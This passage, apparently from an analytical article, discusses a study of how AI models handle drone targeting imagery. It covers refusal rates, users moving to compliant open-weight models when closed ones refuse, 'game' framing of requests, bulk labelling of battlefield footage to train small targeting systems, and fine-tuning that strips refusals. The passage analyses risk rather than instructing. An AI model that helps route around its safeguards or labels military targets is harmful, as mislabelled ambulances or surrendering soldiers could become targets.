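The gap may also have narrowed since September. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the company's most capable open-weight model in its size class. Thinking Machines Lab published a test of writing fast code for AI chips, on which K3.1 Pro solved an average of 60.5 of 69 tasks, up from 55.75 for K3. Opus 5.5 solved 60 and Astra 63, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small solved about 55 and 54. One coding test is weak evidence of how well a model handles drone pictures, and Kimi K3's military scores don't show how K3.1 Pro would do. Still, the open-weight models Vals tested may not be as far behind as Kimi K3 was on the drone software.

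Someone looking for targets needs only one capable model that will comply, so the average behaviour of open-weight models matters less than the behaviour of the most compliant one that can do the job. If Astra refuses, they can try Opus 5.5, and if Anthropic then fixes Opus 5.5, they can download an open-weight model. Better safeguards on closed models would still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run their own, but they wouldn't stop anyone who can run a capable open-weight model that complies.

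### Labelling footage for other systems

Vals sees two obstacles to live guidance, slow replies and too little computing power on board, and both are hard to overcome at present. Even at half a byte per parameter, Inkling 2 Small would need about 300 gigabytes of memory, far more than a small drone's computer normally has. Running the model on a distant server avoids the memory problem but adds delay and requires a radio link that the enemy can jam.

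Vals sees labelling footage as the nearer danger because it has none of these problems. Developers normally train a small image-recognition system on many pictures in which the objects it should find are already marked. Marking them by hand is slow and dull. A large model could do it on a server without time pressure, and the small system trained on the results could then run on a drone.

Occasional refusals only inconvenience someone labelling in bulk, but mistakes are more serious. If the model often draws boxes around ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and nobody corrects the labels, the smaller system trained on them may learn to treat both as targets. That system would not refuse, because it would only have learned to find things.

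The type of access matters more for large sets of images than for a single picture. Someone who sends a closed model tens of thousands of battlefield frames leaves a pattern that the provider could detect, even if every request mentions a game. With a downloaded model, nobody else sees the pictures. The delay and hardware needs that rule out live guidance would only make this work slower and more expensive, and an organised group could rent the computers it needs.

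A closed provider still has to act before the user finishes labeling. After that, the user keeps the labels even if the provider bans the account or updates the model, and can train as many systems on them as they like. Like released weights, the labels can't be taken back.

It is uncertain how much this adds to the danger. Armies can already pay people to draw boxes, and some have collected huge amounts of footage in Ukraine. Smaller groups that have footage but lack trained staff would probably benefit most, which fits Vals's emphasis on non-state actors. Vals did not measure how accurate the models' boxes were, so it is also unclear how well a targeting system trained on them would work.

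### Commercial and military versions

The commercial models Vals tested may behave differently from the versions supplied to armed forces. A military version could refuse less, because its users need it to do targeting, or it could come with extra checks and trained operators. A commercial model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a military version would refuse or how safe it would be. Gaidamashko notes that OpenAI, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, have contracts with the Pentagon, while Anthropic has none in force. It is unknown whether the safeguards the companies promised in November will apply to military use.

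Gaidamashko cites a Congressional Research Service finding that the Pentagon does not yet use leading models directly in autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes such use for now because "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." Opus 5.5's results on the Minab school are decent evidence for this. But Amodei is objecting to the present quality of the technology, and Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving it. A model that reliably excluded schools from its targets would weaken his objection.

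The distinction between commercial and military versions is less clear for open-weight models. An army can download the public weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and train them on its own pictures, without needing a special version from Moonshot AI. The model that Vals tested could therefore be the starting point for a military system, although the extra training might remove its refusals. Outside researchers can at least examine that starting point, which they usually can't do with a model supplied under a classified contract.
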